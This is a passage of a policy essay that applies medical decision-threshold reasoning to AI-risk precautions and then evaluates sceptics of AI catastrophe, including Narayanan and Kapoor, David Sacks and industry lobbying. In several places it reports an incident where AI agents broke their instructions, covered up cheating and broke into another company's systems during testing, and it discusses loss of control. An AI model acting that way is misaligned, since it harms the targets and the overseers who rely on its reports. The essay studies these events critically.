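A doctor who suspects a disease and has no more tests to run must decide whether to treat it. Treating a healthy patient does needless harm, while a sick patient who goes untreated misses the benefit of treatment. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely the disease must be before treatment is the better choice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the derivation and its assumptions.

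The same reasoning works for any claimed danger. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. If we act, we pay F when there was no danger, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If we do nothing, we pay M when the danger was real, so the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

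p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and 1 per cent if missing the danger is 99 times worse than a false alarm.

The formula allows only two choices, although we can often investigate further before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds this option by setting two thresholds: the doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between. The formula also assumes that the precaution works. Strictly, M is only the loss that acting would prevent, so an unreliable precaution has a smaller M and a higher threshold. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the model to treatments that sometimes fail.

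The harm from each error must also not depend on the probability, and all harms must be measured on a single scale, on which a unit of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for patients who mind the harms of treatment more or less than the harms of the disease. It is much harder to agree on a weight for comparing a lost investment with a death.

### A firm and the public

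The numbers in this example are invented. A firm wants to sell a product that may be dangerous, and the precaution is to keep it off the market. In the last two rows, only the public's cost of a false alarm changes.

| Who counts the costs | False alarm (F) | Missed danger (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 9 | 11 | 45% |
| The public | 1 | 179 | about 0.6% |
| Both together | 10 | 190 | 5% |
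| The public, if a false alarm costs it 60 | 60 | 179 | about 25% |
| Both together, if a false alarm costs the public 60 | 69 | 190 | about 27% |

If everyone in the first three rows agrees that the product has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the public wants it banned, and so would anyone who added up all the costs. The firm does not, because 20 per cent is far below its own threshold. Its managers differ from everyone else only about how high the probability has to be, but they will probably say that the evidence is not strong enough yet, which sounds like a claim about the science. We can identify the real disagreement by asking people how likely they think the danger is, and then how likely it would have to be before they acted.

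The joint threshold is close to the public's because 180 of the 200 units at stake are the public's. A firm that designed its safety studies as if 45 per cent were everybody's threshold would show the intolerance for producer risks that Biddle and Leuschner describe in their third condition.

Liability can remove this conflict. If a court would make the firm pay the public 160 units after a missed danger, the firm's M would rise to 171 and the public's would fall to 19. Both thresholds would then be 5 per cent. This works only if the firm can pay and there are survivors to compensate, so liability is much less useful against a catastrophe.

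Now suppose that a false alarm would also delay medicines or deprive people of income, and so cost the public 60 units instead of 1. The public's threshold rises from about 0.6 to about 25 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Someone who opposes the ban when the probability of danger is 10 per cent may therefore be defending the public's interests as well as the firm's. Whether they are right depends on the 60-unit estimate, which needs to be checked as carefully as the probability.

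### Who would pay in the case of AI

With AI, the harm from each error depends heavily on the precaution. A rule that developers must report dangerous incidents does very little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The table gives rough judgements about a more drastic precaution, a pause of several years in training more capable systems.

| Group | If the pause was a false alarm | If the danger was real and nobody acted |
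|---|---|---|
| Developers | Lose revenue, and perhaps their lead over rivals | Face lawsuits and regulation after a limited disaster, and die in the worst one |
| Investors | Lose part of what they invested | Lose at most their investment in a limited disaster, and die in the worst one |
| Makers of open models, which anyone can download | May lose their whole business if the rules require a way to withdraw a model | Cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous |
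| Workers | Lose some higher pay and new jobs, but keep jobs that AI would have replaced | Suffer the harm with little power to prevent it |
| Patients | Wait longer for treatments, and some die waiting | Suffer the harm, though the very ill have fewer years to lose |
| People in poorer countries | Wait longer for cheap medical and educational help | Suffer the harm with fewer resources to recover |
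| Future generations | Lose little from a short pause, but much from a permanent one | May never exist |

Saeri and colleagues provide some evidence about the last column. Their panel rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations were to each of 24 risks from AI. It rated users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. Developers typically scored in the middle, because they could be sued or regulated but would escape most of the direct harm. Companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest. But the panel held developers and governments mainly responsible for reducing the risks. The researchers call this a moral hazard, meaning that the people who could prevent the harm don't bear most of it. They did not ask who would suffer from unnecessary precautions, so their results cover only one of the two errors.

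In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concentrates on the cost of not building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could eventually prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. He concludes that launching superintelligence at once rather than never would lengthen the average life unless the chance that it would kill everyone were above 97 per cent.

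This is the threshold formula with years of life as the unit. Each person would lose 1,360 years if a safe superintelligence were refused and 40 if a deadly one were launched, so the threshold is 1,360 divided by the total of 1,400, or 97 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how much life a safe superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

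Bostrom does not recommend gambling at those odds. Once he allows for the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, the best choice in his models is usually a delay of a few months to several years. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström still places the paper among arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

Bostrom also deliberately leaves out future generations, and counting them can reverse the result. If each person alive today stands for a million years of life among people not yet born, and we ignore what those people would gain from superintelligence, the threshold falls from 97 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. Two people could accept every factual claim in Bostrom's paper and still reach opposite conclusions because only one of them counts people who do not exist yet.

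### Whether producers and the public still divide

Biddle and Leuschner's fourth condition is that the two kinds of error largely harm different parties. This condition fits the more limited harms from AI well. For example, a company that releases a model earns the revenue, while patients are hurt if the model helps criminals attack hospitals.

It fits extinction less well, because the public is divided. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things being equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. If a new treatment would give a patient with two years to live another 30, that patient would lose 30 years to a false alarm and two to a missed danger, so the threshold for supporting a pause is about a 94 per cent chance of danger. For a child with 70 years ahead, who would gain only ten from the same advances, the threshold is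 12.5 per cent. A worker whom the new system would replace might support a pause even if there were no danger. None of these people is a producer, but their thresholds differ too much for one to represent them all.

The people who build AI would also die if it killed everyone, but this gives them less reason to be careful than one might expect. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, because they count their own deaths but not the loss of everyone who might have lived later. Those who take part in a successful launch may also gain more money and glory than anyone else.

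Competition weakens the safeguard further. A developer that slows down alone bears the whole cost, and its rivals may build the dangerous system anyway, so its managers could be as frightened as anyone and still carry on. If the firm in the invented example could prevent only a tenth of its own loss by holding back, its M would fall from 11 to 1.1 and its threshold would rise from 45 to 89 per cent.

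The labels "producer" and "public" are therefore too crude for the largest risks. It is better to ask who can decide on a particular precaution, and how far that person's threshold is from the joint threshold, which takes everyone's losses into account. A developer's managers usually have a higher threshold than the joint one, for the reasons above. But someone who would lose little from a pause and could help impose one may have a threshold that is too low.

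### When the loss is nearly unlimited

As M grows, the threshold falls towards zero. The philosopher Huw Price defends this as ordinary risk management in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit for species-threatening AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. He accepts that this puts a much heavier burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger than on people who warn of it, but considers this no more unfair than requiring the prosecution, rather than the defence, to prove its case in a criminal court.

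Price is right that the burdens can be unequal. But if M is practically unlimited, it makes no difference whether a sceptic argues for 1 per cent or one in a million, because both probabilities are above the threshold. Any research that makes people less worried then seems to expose everyone to an intolerable risk. All but the second of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions become very easy to meet, so the verdict depends on the second, which is whether the research broke a rule. The problem is worse with Miller's fairness condition, because applying it could mean condemning an excellent study simply for being reassuring.

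Philosophers have encountered this problem in other settings. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of giving 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

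They prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something vastly better. A *timid* theory sometimes rules out a slightly greater risk, however much there is to gain. The remaining theories rank options inconsistently, so A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same problem arises with losses. Someone who treats M as unlimited is reckless about losses, and would accept enormous, certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of something worse.

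One possible solution is to limit how bad an outcome can be. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that this works for losses, since an extra year of suffering seems to matter no less when many others have come before it. But if we count only people alive today, extinction would kill at most about eight billion. If a precaution delayed medicines and eight million people died as a result, the threshold would be about 0.1 per cent. That is low, but a sceptic could still produce evidence that the danger falls below it. The loss becomes nearly unlimited only when we count future generations too.

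Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities, as Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. But Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who did this would not care whether an ignored risk became a thousand times less likely or its outcome far worse. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either fails to prevent reckless choices or makes people's preferences circular.

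Price's simpler reply is that the probabilities people actually give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and the survey answers support him. A sceptic who wants to ignore the danger as a remote possibility must first show that it is remote, and mentioning these paradoxes doesn't show that. But Price's argument is about taking the risk *seriously*, which costs very little. It justifies paying for research and listening to warnings at a low probability, but not banning the technology at the same probability, because a ban has a much larger F.

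### Precautions that cannot be undone

The precautionary principle is the usual attempt to put this kind of caution into law. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) describes it as saying that when an activity can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, we should act to prevent the catastrophe even before science has fully established cause and effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents it as one proposal for making decisions when the stakes are high and important information is missing. Critics worry that it applies to almost everything, so LSE's *Risky Business* recommends a version that separates systemic, global risks from local ones. That version would still cover an AI catastrophe while excluding most everyday hazards.

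The principle helps most when one error is clearly worse than the other. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) makes this point about a different question, whether AI systems themselves can be harmed. It argues that simply erring on the side of caution may not be possible if the two errors are about equally severe.

Drastic precautions against AI could themselves do severe and permanent damage. Bostrom lists ways a pause might go wrong. Governments might build a strong control apparatus to enforce it and move towards totalitarianism. Development might continue in secret or in the military. A temporary pause might turn into a permanent ban, so that nobody ever got the benefits of AI. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are.

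Even a small chance of such an outcome keeps the threshold above zero. Suppose that enforcing a worldwide ban has a 2 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny half as bad as the catastrophe itself. The ban's expected harm is then 1 per cent of the catastrophe's, so the ban is worth having only if it removes a more than 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. This threshold stays the same however bad the catastrophe would be, because the tyranny is assumed to be half as bad.

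People who support a ban can reply that 2 per cent is too high, or that tyrannies eventually end and extinction doesn't. These replies are reasonable, but they are claims about F, and the ban's supporters have to defend them with evidence. Measures that are easy to reverse have a great advantage, because an official can require independent testing at a probability that would not justify a ban, then tighten or drop the requirement as results come in. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, it is similarly better to launch early if a system keeps passing its tests and to wait if it keeps failing, provided that the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

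### Acting on a danger and believing in it

The formula gives the probability at which we should *act* on a danger, which may be far below the probability at which we should *believe* in it. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most of them expect no fire. A sceptic can consistently think that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely and support expensive precautions against it. A pessimist who shows that we should act at 1 per cent has not shown that the probability is higher than 1 per cent.

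Mixing up the two leads people to count the same cost twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in medicine, where the outcome a treatment is meant to prevent can be counted in both the probability and the value of the result. A researcher might think a danger has a 2 per cent chance of being real but report 10 per cent to be on the safe side. An official who acts on risks above 5 per cent will then act on the report. But that threshold already allowed for the cost of missing the danger, so at 2 per cent the official should have waited. A sceptic who lowers an estimate because regulation is expensive makes the same mistake in the other direction.

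This seems to support Rudner's critics, who wanted scientists to report probabilities and let others decide which hypotheses to accept. Doctors can already separate these two tasks, because Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds depend on the benefits and risks of treatment, not on the estimated probability that the patient is ill. If AI researchers did the same, neither side could easily present a preference about regulation as a finding about the danger.

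Researchers would still have to consider the consequences of error, though. Rudner's reply is that reporting a probability already means accepting it. A more practical problem is that researchers have to choose which animals to test, or how to score a model that cheats, before there is any probability to report, and the official may never hear about these choices. Price quotes Heather Douglas, who rejects the idea of isolating scientists from the consequences of their errors because we expect everyone else to think about theirs.

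*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recommends that AI safety researchers choose assumptions that make them less likely to conclude wrongly that a design is safe, and notes that this can mean rejecting more designs that would have worked. This is a sensible way to decide what to build. But it would be a mistake to cite a rejected design later as proof that safe AI is impossible, since the design may have been rejected as a precaution without being shown to be unsafe.

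Researchers can therefore properly consider the harm each error would cause when they decide which error a study should guard against and how thoroughly to check a result before publishing it, as long as they say so. That harm should not change the probability they report. A sceptic who honestly estimates the danger at 1 per cent, using sound methods, does not treat anyone unfairly just because the possible loss is enormous, but an official who reads that estimate and decides the danger is low enough to ignore may well be treating people unfairly.

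## Judging sceptics of AI risk

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs a research group on global catastrophes, asked whether doubt about the dangers of AI could become as useful to AI companies as doubt that smoking causes cancer had been to tobacco companies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises the first of his two papers on this. He concluded that some people were already using such doubt politically, though far less than on climate change, and that it could work very well if more people tried. Much of what he speculated about has since happened, so we can compare his forecast with events before judging any particular sceptic.

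### What Baum expected

Baum sorted doubts about superintelligence by their purpose. People voice *intellectual scepticism* to understand the subject better, and *politicised scepticism* to achieve something else. The same remark can serve both purposes. The distinction is as hard to apply as any other test of motive. Baum thought that the psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts about superintelligence were poorly informed and served a larger story about human progress, but he admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives.

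He considered two ways in which scepticism might become political. One was the tobacco strategy, which others had since used on acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. In the other, which was more particular to AI, researchers might play down grand predictions to protect their field's reputation and funding, because funders had punished them when earlier predictions failed. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, for example, the British Science Research Council slashed its support for AI.

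Baum had several reasons to worry that companies would promote doubt about superintelligence. Some of the world's largest corporations were working on general-purpose AI and could afford a campaign as big as the tobacco industry's. Some of them also ran the search engines and social networks through which people get their news. Many computer scientists already sincerely doubted superintelligence, so a company would not need to pay anyone to express doubt. The people who understood the technology best were also the ones building it, as if tobacco agronomists had been in charge of studying cancer. The uncertainty would also be hard to remove. Climate projections rest partly on physics that a student can demonstrate in a laboratory, but there is no comparably simple theory of intelligence.

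He also had reasons for doubt. Nobody was running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was polite and took place in academic journals. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni apologised for including a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Of 45 projects to build general-purpose AI, only two dismissed concerns about the risks. Companies tend to manufacture doubt only when regulation threatens their profits, and in 2018 it was unclear how profitable the technology would be. They might also prefer to express concern about the risks, as polluters advertise their concern for the environment, in the hope that looking responsible would keep regulators away.

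Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and he allowed that politicised scepticism could do good if it prevented harmful regulation. In *October Newsletter*, he explains that his second paper is about remedies and concentrates on stopping misinformation before it spreads, because people rarely unlearn it.

The regulation has now arrived, at least in Europe. *'Big AI' is subverting regulations just like tobacco and oil firms* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the European Union delayed enforcement of its AI Act and cut back the rules after months of angry complaints from AI companies. Baum was right that companies would resist costly rules. He was less right about the experts, because the people who build these systems did not become a reliable source of sceptics. Several of the most frightening warnings of September 2026 came from people who build them or had recently stopped. Some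 company leaders have expressed concern, as Baum thought they might, and some observers suspect their motives. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the theory that executives want to slow AI down because they can't afford to keep spending so much on it.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics say they are only doing what scientists should do when a large claim has little evidence. The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who has attended many meetings about AI risk, compares them to services in someone else's church. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) argues that speculation is limited only by imagination, so people who want to prevent harm should first work out which harms are most likely. He thinks there is ample evidence that automated systems misclassify people, but only flimsy evidence that they are on the way to superintelligence. He also complains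 that people in the field treat peer review of companies' claims as optional.

The Breakthrough Journal essay is by writers who have spent much of their careers criticising environmentalists' predictions of disaster and who claim no expertise in computing. They recommend examining each step of the path to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any precise-looking number. They expect the new risks to resemble old ones more than either side admits.

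This is good advice, and people can follow it without being complacent. The same essay accepts that the agents in the Hugging Face incident broke their instructions and covered up their cheating, though it sees little sign that they were acting of their own volition. Salvaggio likewise says that most people who worry about AI risk are well-meaning experts, not frauds. He adds that belief in superintelligence can itself be dangerous, because people who think a system is nearly superhuman may trust it with work it cannot do.

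Demanding evidence is a scientific virtue only if some evidence would be enough. A sceptic who will accept nothing short of an actual catastrophe fails Miller's condition that thresholds be workable, because nobody can meet that threshold in time to be useful. Sceptics also have to take new events into account. In October 2025 Salvaggio described the technology as fragile and "hopelessly stupid", and attributed many of its apparent improvements to presentation. Better presentation doesn't explain how hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems in the incidents of July 2026, although those incidents don't show that AI is close to superintelligence.

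So it isn't enough to ask whether someone is being sceptical. The same five questions can be put to very different sceptics:

1. Which claim does the dissenter deny?
2. Does the evidence meet standards that both sides share?
3. Who pays if the dissenter is wrong?
4. Who funds the view, and how does it spread?
5. What has it done to research?

### Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology"

The best-known scholarly argument on the sceptical side is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity or the internet. It may transform society, but they expect this to take decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws.

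Narayanan and Kapoor dislike being called sceptics. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that their view could seem sceptical only inside "the Silicon Valley bubble". Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, reports that Narayanan said in 2026 that threats to humanity's existence were valid things to worry about and that he was glad people were researching them. They still belong among the sceptics because they think catastrophic misalignment is too speculative to justify strong restrictions. They use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user.

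A risk is speculative, in the sense used here, if we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Early in 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation today will reveal whether one will happen in the next ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of catastrophic misalignment speculative, like that of the asteroid.

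These sceptics reject the claim that catastrophe is likely unless AI development stops, which is an open question, and they oppose using numerical estimates of its probability to make policy. They do not claim that the danger is negligible or deny that agents exceed their instructions. They argue that an insurer can price car accidents from past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, while people who estimate the risk from AI have neither past cases nor a precise model.

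The objection to these numbers is sound, but it also applies to low estimates, since one in a million is no easier to justify than 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main published reply, objects to creating a category of speculative risks and then giving it low priority. The asteroid YR4 supports the paper's objection. Its risk was speculative, but astronomers kept measuring until they had resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection, since they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself and to fund more research on risks.

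#### How good the evidence is

Much of their evidence is historical. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little to raise measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals also have reasons to adopt new tools slowly. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

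These sources are respectable and anyone can check them. They support the economic half of the argument better than the half about safety, because criminals don't have to be cautious about new tools the way hospitals do. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) concedes that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Its case about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and its examples, such as automatic tools for finding software flaws, come mostly from the past.

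It is also hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. They describe their essay as a worldview rather than a proposition, and their guide says that neither a disappointing new model nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. If no news could count against their view, it is not much use as a forecast. But they do make some predictions that researchers can test. They say that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* also recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

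The Hugging Face incident was a harder test than either prediction. The 2025 essay argued that organisations give a system serious responsibilities only after it has proved itself in less serious ones, so a system that misread its instructions would fail early and its owners would redesign it. The guide stated the general principle that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them. The early test protected nobody, because the harm happened during the test. One could reply that an agent with internet access has in effect been deployed, whatever its developer calls the exercise. This reply saves the principle, but only by making "deployment" start much sooner than most readers of the essay would have supposed.

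Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incident in September 2026 with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay of more than 13,000 words. It distinguishes *alignment*, which means giving a system the right aims, from *control*, which means limiting what a system can do whatever its aims are. A year earlier they had written that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. They now write that control is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods, usable tools and changes to how AI companies are run. They still think that known methods would have prevented the July attack.

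That is a real change of position, and it makes their view easier to defend. It also moves them away from the claim that present safeguards are good enough, which their earlier confidence nearly supported.

#### Who would pay, and who benefits now

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the public would be harmed if they are wrong. They favour making powerful AI widely available, partly through open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend such measures cautiously and say that governments should be ready to change course.

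They also think the opposite mistake would harm the public. In their view, limits on who may have powerful AI would be harder to enforce than controls on nuclear weapons, because no ingredient is as scarce as enriched uranium and rivals catch up within months. Governments would therefore need ever stronger powers over what people may build and publish. The historical example they give is encryption software, which the American government once restricted in case it helped criminals. The government also began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

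Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One can doubt how much weight this principle deserves against the risk of an irreversible disaster. Applied strictly, it would rule out strong precautions against any danger that experts still dispute, including one that turned out to be real. But it is a political principle about when to act, which they state openly, and it doesn't distort their evidence.

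Their argument also does not protect producers at the public's expense. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they support transparency rules, mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review that their argument does not extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes or lost jobs. Some companies do benefit from the argument, chiefly those that make open models, but this is a side effect that almost any argument about regulation would have.

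Narayanan and Kapoor's affiliations are public. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton and was a visiting researcher at the Knight Institute, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate at Princeton and a fellow at Mozilla. An anonymous reviewer and the members of a workshop commented on their 2025 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning the essay into a book and it has made them better known, so they have something to lose by abandoning the idea. They also report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries found the essay reassuring because it supported what they already thought. Baum had this situation in mind when he warned that other people can use honest scepticism. However, an executive who adopts AI slowly after reading the essay has not harmed anyone's research.

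Its effect on research seems to have been mildly good. By September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them, and were working on a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives very soon. They declined to answer one member of that team, Scott Alexander, point by point, because they thought he had talked past them and they would do the same to him. On Rolin's idea of sharing the work of answering critics, this might have counted slightly against them if they had not also debated Alexander's colleagues in person. The AI Futures Project thanked them for their effort in those debates. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list further work that others can examine, including an August 2026 paper that argues from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.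 Two cases are very few, but the paper's title describes the evidence as early.

"AI as Normal Technology" is therefore legitimate dissent. It denies nothing that experts have settled and breaks no obvious shared standard, and its authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, have changed their minds in public. It could still be wrong. Its safety argument now rests heavily on the claim that known methods would have stopped the July attack. If somebody repeated the test with those methods properly in place and the agents escaped anyway, that would seriously damage the argument. But the dissent would stop being legitimate only if Narayanan and Kapoor then kept reassuring officials as if nobody had done the experiment.

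### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, posted on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. As Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that he said a few billionaires had paid to frighten people about "Godlike" AI. The billionaires belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Sacks based his claim about the funding on the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of these groups and traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. As evidence of the groups' effect on public opinion, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought that AI would do more good than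 harm.

Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that AI has enormous potential and poses unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree. Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately answer Roytburg's request for comment.

Sacks's claim is about why people believe that AI is dangerous, not whether they are right. Tobacco executives, by contrast, denied that smoking causes cancer. Somebody could accept everything Sacks says about the donors and still think that AI agents exceed their instructions, or that there is a serious chance of catastrophe. As Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously is no argument against it.

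The evidence does not show that the donors' spending changed public opinion. China and the United States differ in their governments, newspapers, economies and recent history, and any of these could explain a gap between two polls. To show an effect, Sacks would need to compare opinion before and after the donors began spending, or compare people who had seen the campaigns with people who had not. Nor did all of the $1 billion go to publicity. Weiss-Blatt's figure covers efforts to study and reduce the risk as well as to warn about it, and some of Open Philanthropy's money has paid for technical research at OpenAI and Anthropic.

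Adelstein also said that most people's worries about AI concern cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the billionaires' worries. If so, the campaign was ineffective. But he offered no figures, and the Politico poll of September 2026 suggests that many Americans also worry about extinction. The poll doesn't show that donors caused this worry.

Investors in AI would gain from lighter regulation if Sacks persuaded people that their fears were artificial, and everyone else would suffer most of the harm if the fears were justified. Sacks would answer that the public also loses if America regulates itself out of the race with China. That argument about the harm a false alarm would do deserves consideration, but it does not depend on where the fears came from.

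#### Lobbying and the capture study

Sacks is one official, and the industry has other ways to influence policy. In May 2026 researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Trinity College Dublin, Delft University of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University published a study called "Big AI's Regulatory Capture". They use "capture" to mean that public bodies come to serve an industry instead of the citizens they are supposed to protect. Robinson reports that they searched 100 news stories for known patterns of corporate influence. The stories covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the European AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

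The most common pattern was trying to shape the discussion itself. In the examples Robinson gives, companies and their allies said that regulation stifles innovation, or called it red tape, which prepared the way for demands to deregulate. The researchers accuse the European Commission of uncritically following the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before it was fully in force. The next most common pattern was evading the law, either by breaking it or by interpreting rules, such as those on copyright and privacy, in contentious ways. The researchers also found lobbying, and people moving between government and industry. They think the industry's power is so corrosive that governments should treat it as an emergency.

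News stories can show that these things happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often, because reporters prefer a story about undue influence to one about an official who listened to a company and then ignored it. Counting stories also can't show whether the lobbying worked, or whether the Commission would have simplified the Act anyway. The study's conclusion about an emergency goes well beyond what 100 articles could establish.

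The comparison with tobacco also needs care. A company that calls a rule red tape is claiming that a false alarm would be expensive, and it may still accept that the danger is real. A tobacco company could have called a warning label too expensive without denying that cigarettes cause cancer. Most of what Robinson describes is ordinary self-interested argument about costs, which officials should check but not treat as denial.

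An interested party sometimes has a valid point. After the July attack, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) calls this mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while regulators were under pressure to restrict them. But it also explains that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell chips, also argue that defenders need access to powerful models.

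Money for politicians is harder to defend in this way, because it doesn't contain an argument. The Register, which published Robinson's article, has also run a story headlined "US tech giants open their wallets for AI-friendly politicians". Such spending falls outside Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, which concern research, but it is relevant to Miller's condition of political legitimacy. Whether it makes a particular law illegitimate depends on how much companies spent, what they asked for and whether the other side could be heard.

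#### Pressure on researchers

Sacks's accusation could affect research even though he presented no research himself. When a government official calls a whole field's funding "propaganda money", researchers in that field have a reason to be careful, as did the health researchers Kempner studied, whose grants were publicly attacked. We can use this analogy only to decide what to look for, and Kempner's researchers, unlike those in a field criticised as a whole, had been attacked personally.

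Sceptics can face pressure too. Salvaggio says that people in policy meetings apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts about superintelligence, and that this seems to gain them credibility. His account is anecdotal, but it describes people softening a view because of how others might react, which is how self-censorship usually begins.

Sacks's claim is badly supported, and officials should not rely on it. But it does not meet the four conditions, because it contains no dissenting research that could break a field's standards, and a bad argument about public opinion need not impede the study of AI. The lobbying is more worrying because it has a clear commercial motive and has coincided with weaker rules, so Miller's condition of legitimacy may well count against it. But it is the same offence as the tobacco industry's only if companies are denying what they know.

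Polls showing that distrust rose where the donors' campaigns ran, and not elsewhere, would make Sacks's claim much more plausible. Evidence that researchers had dropped topics or lost grants because of such accusations, or that companies had used legal demands to silence their critics, would support the opposite judgement. A subpoena alone would not prove that aim, since a company may have an ordinary legal reason for sending one, and its explanation deserves the same scrutiny as the critic's complaint. The most damaging evidence about the lobbying would be internal documents, like those Judge Kessler read, showing that a company privately accepted a danger while telling officials it was imaginary.

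## Judging those who find the prevailing view too optimistic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop trying to build superhuman AI. Dario Amodei, whose company is trying to build it, wants everyone to go more slowly. All three think the prevailing view understates the danger, so the five questions put to the sceptics apply to them as well. But their interests and the claims they deny are very different.

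### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

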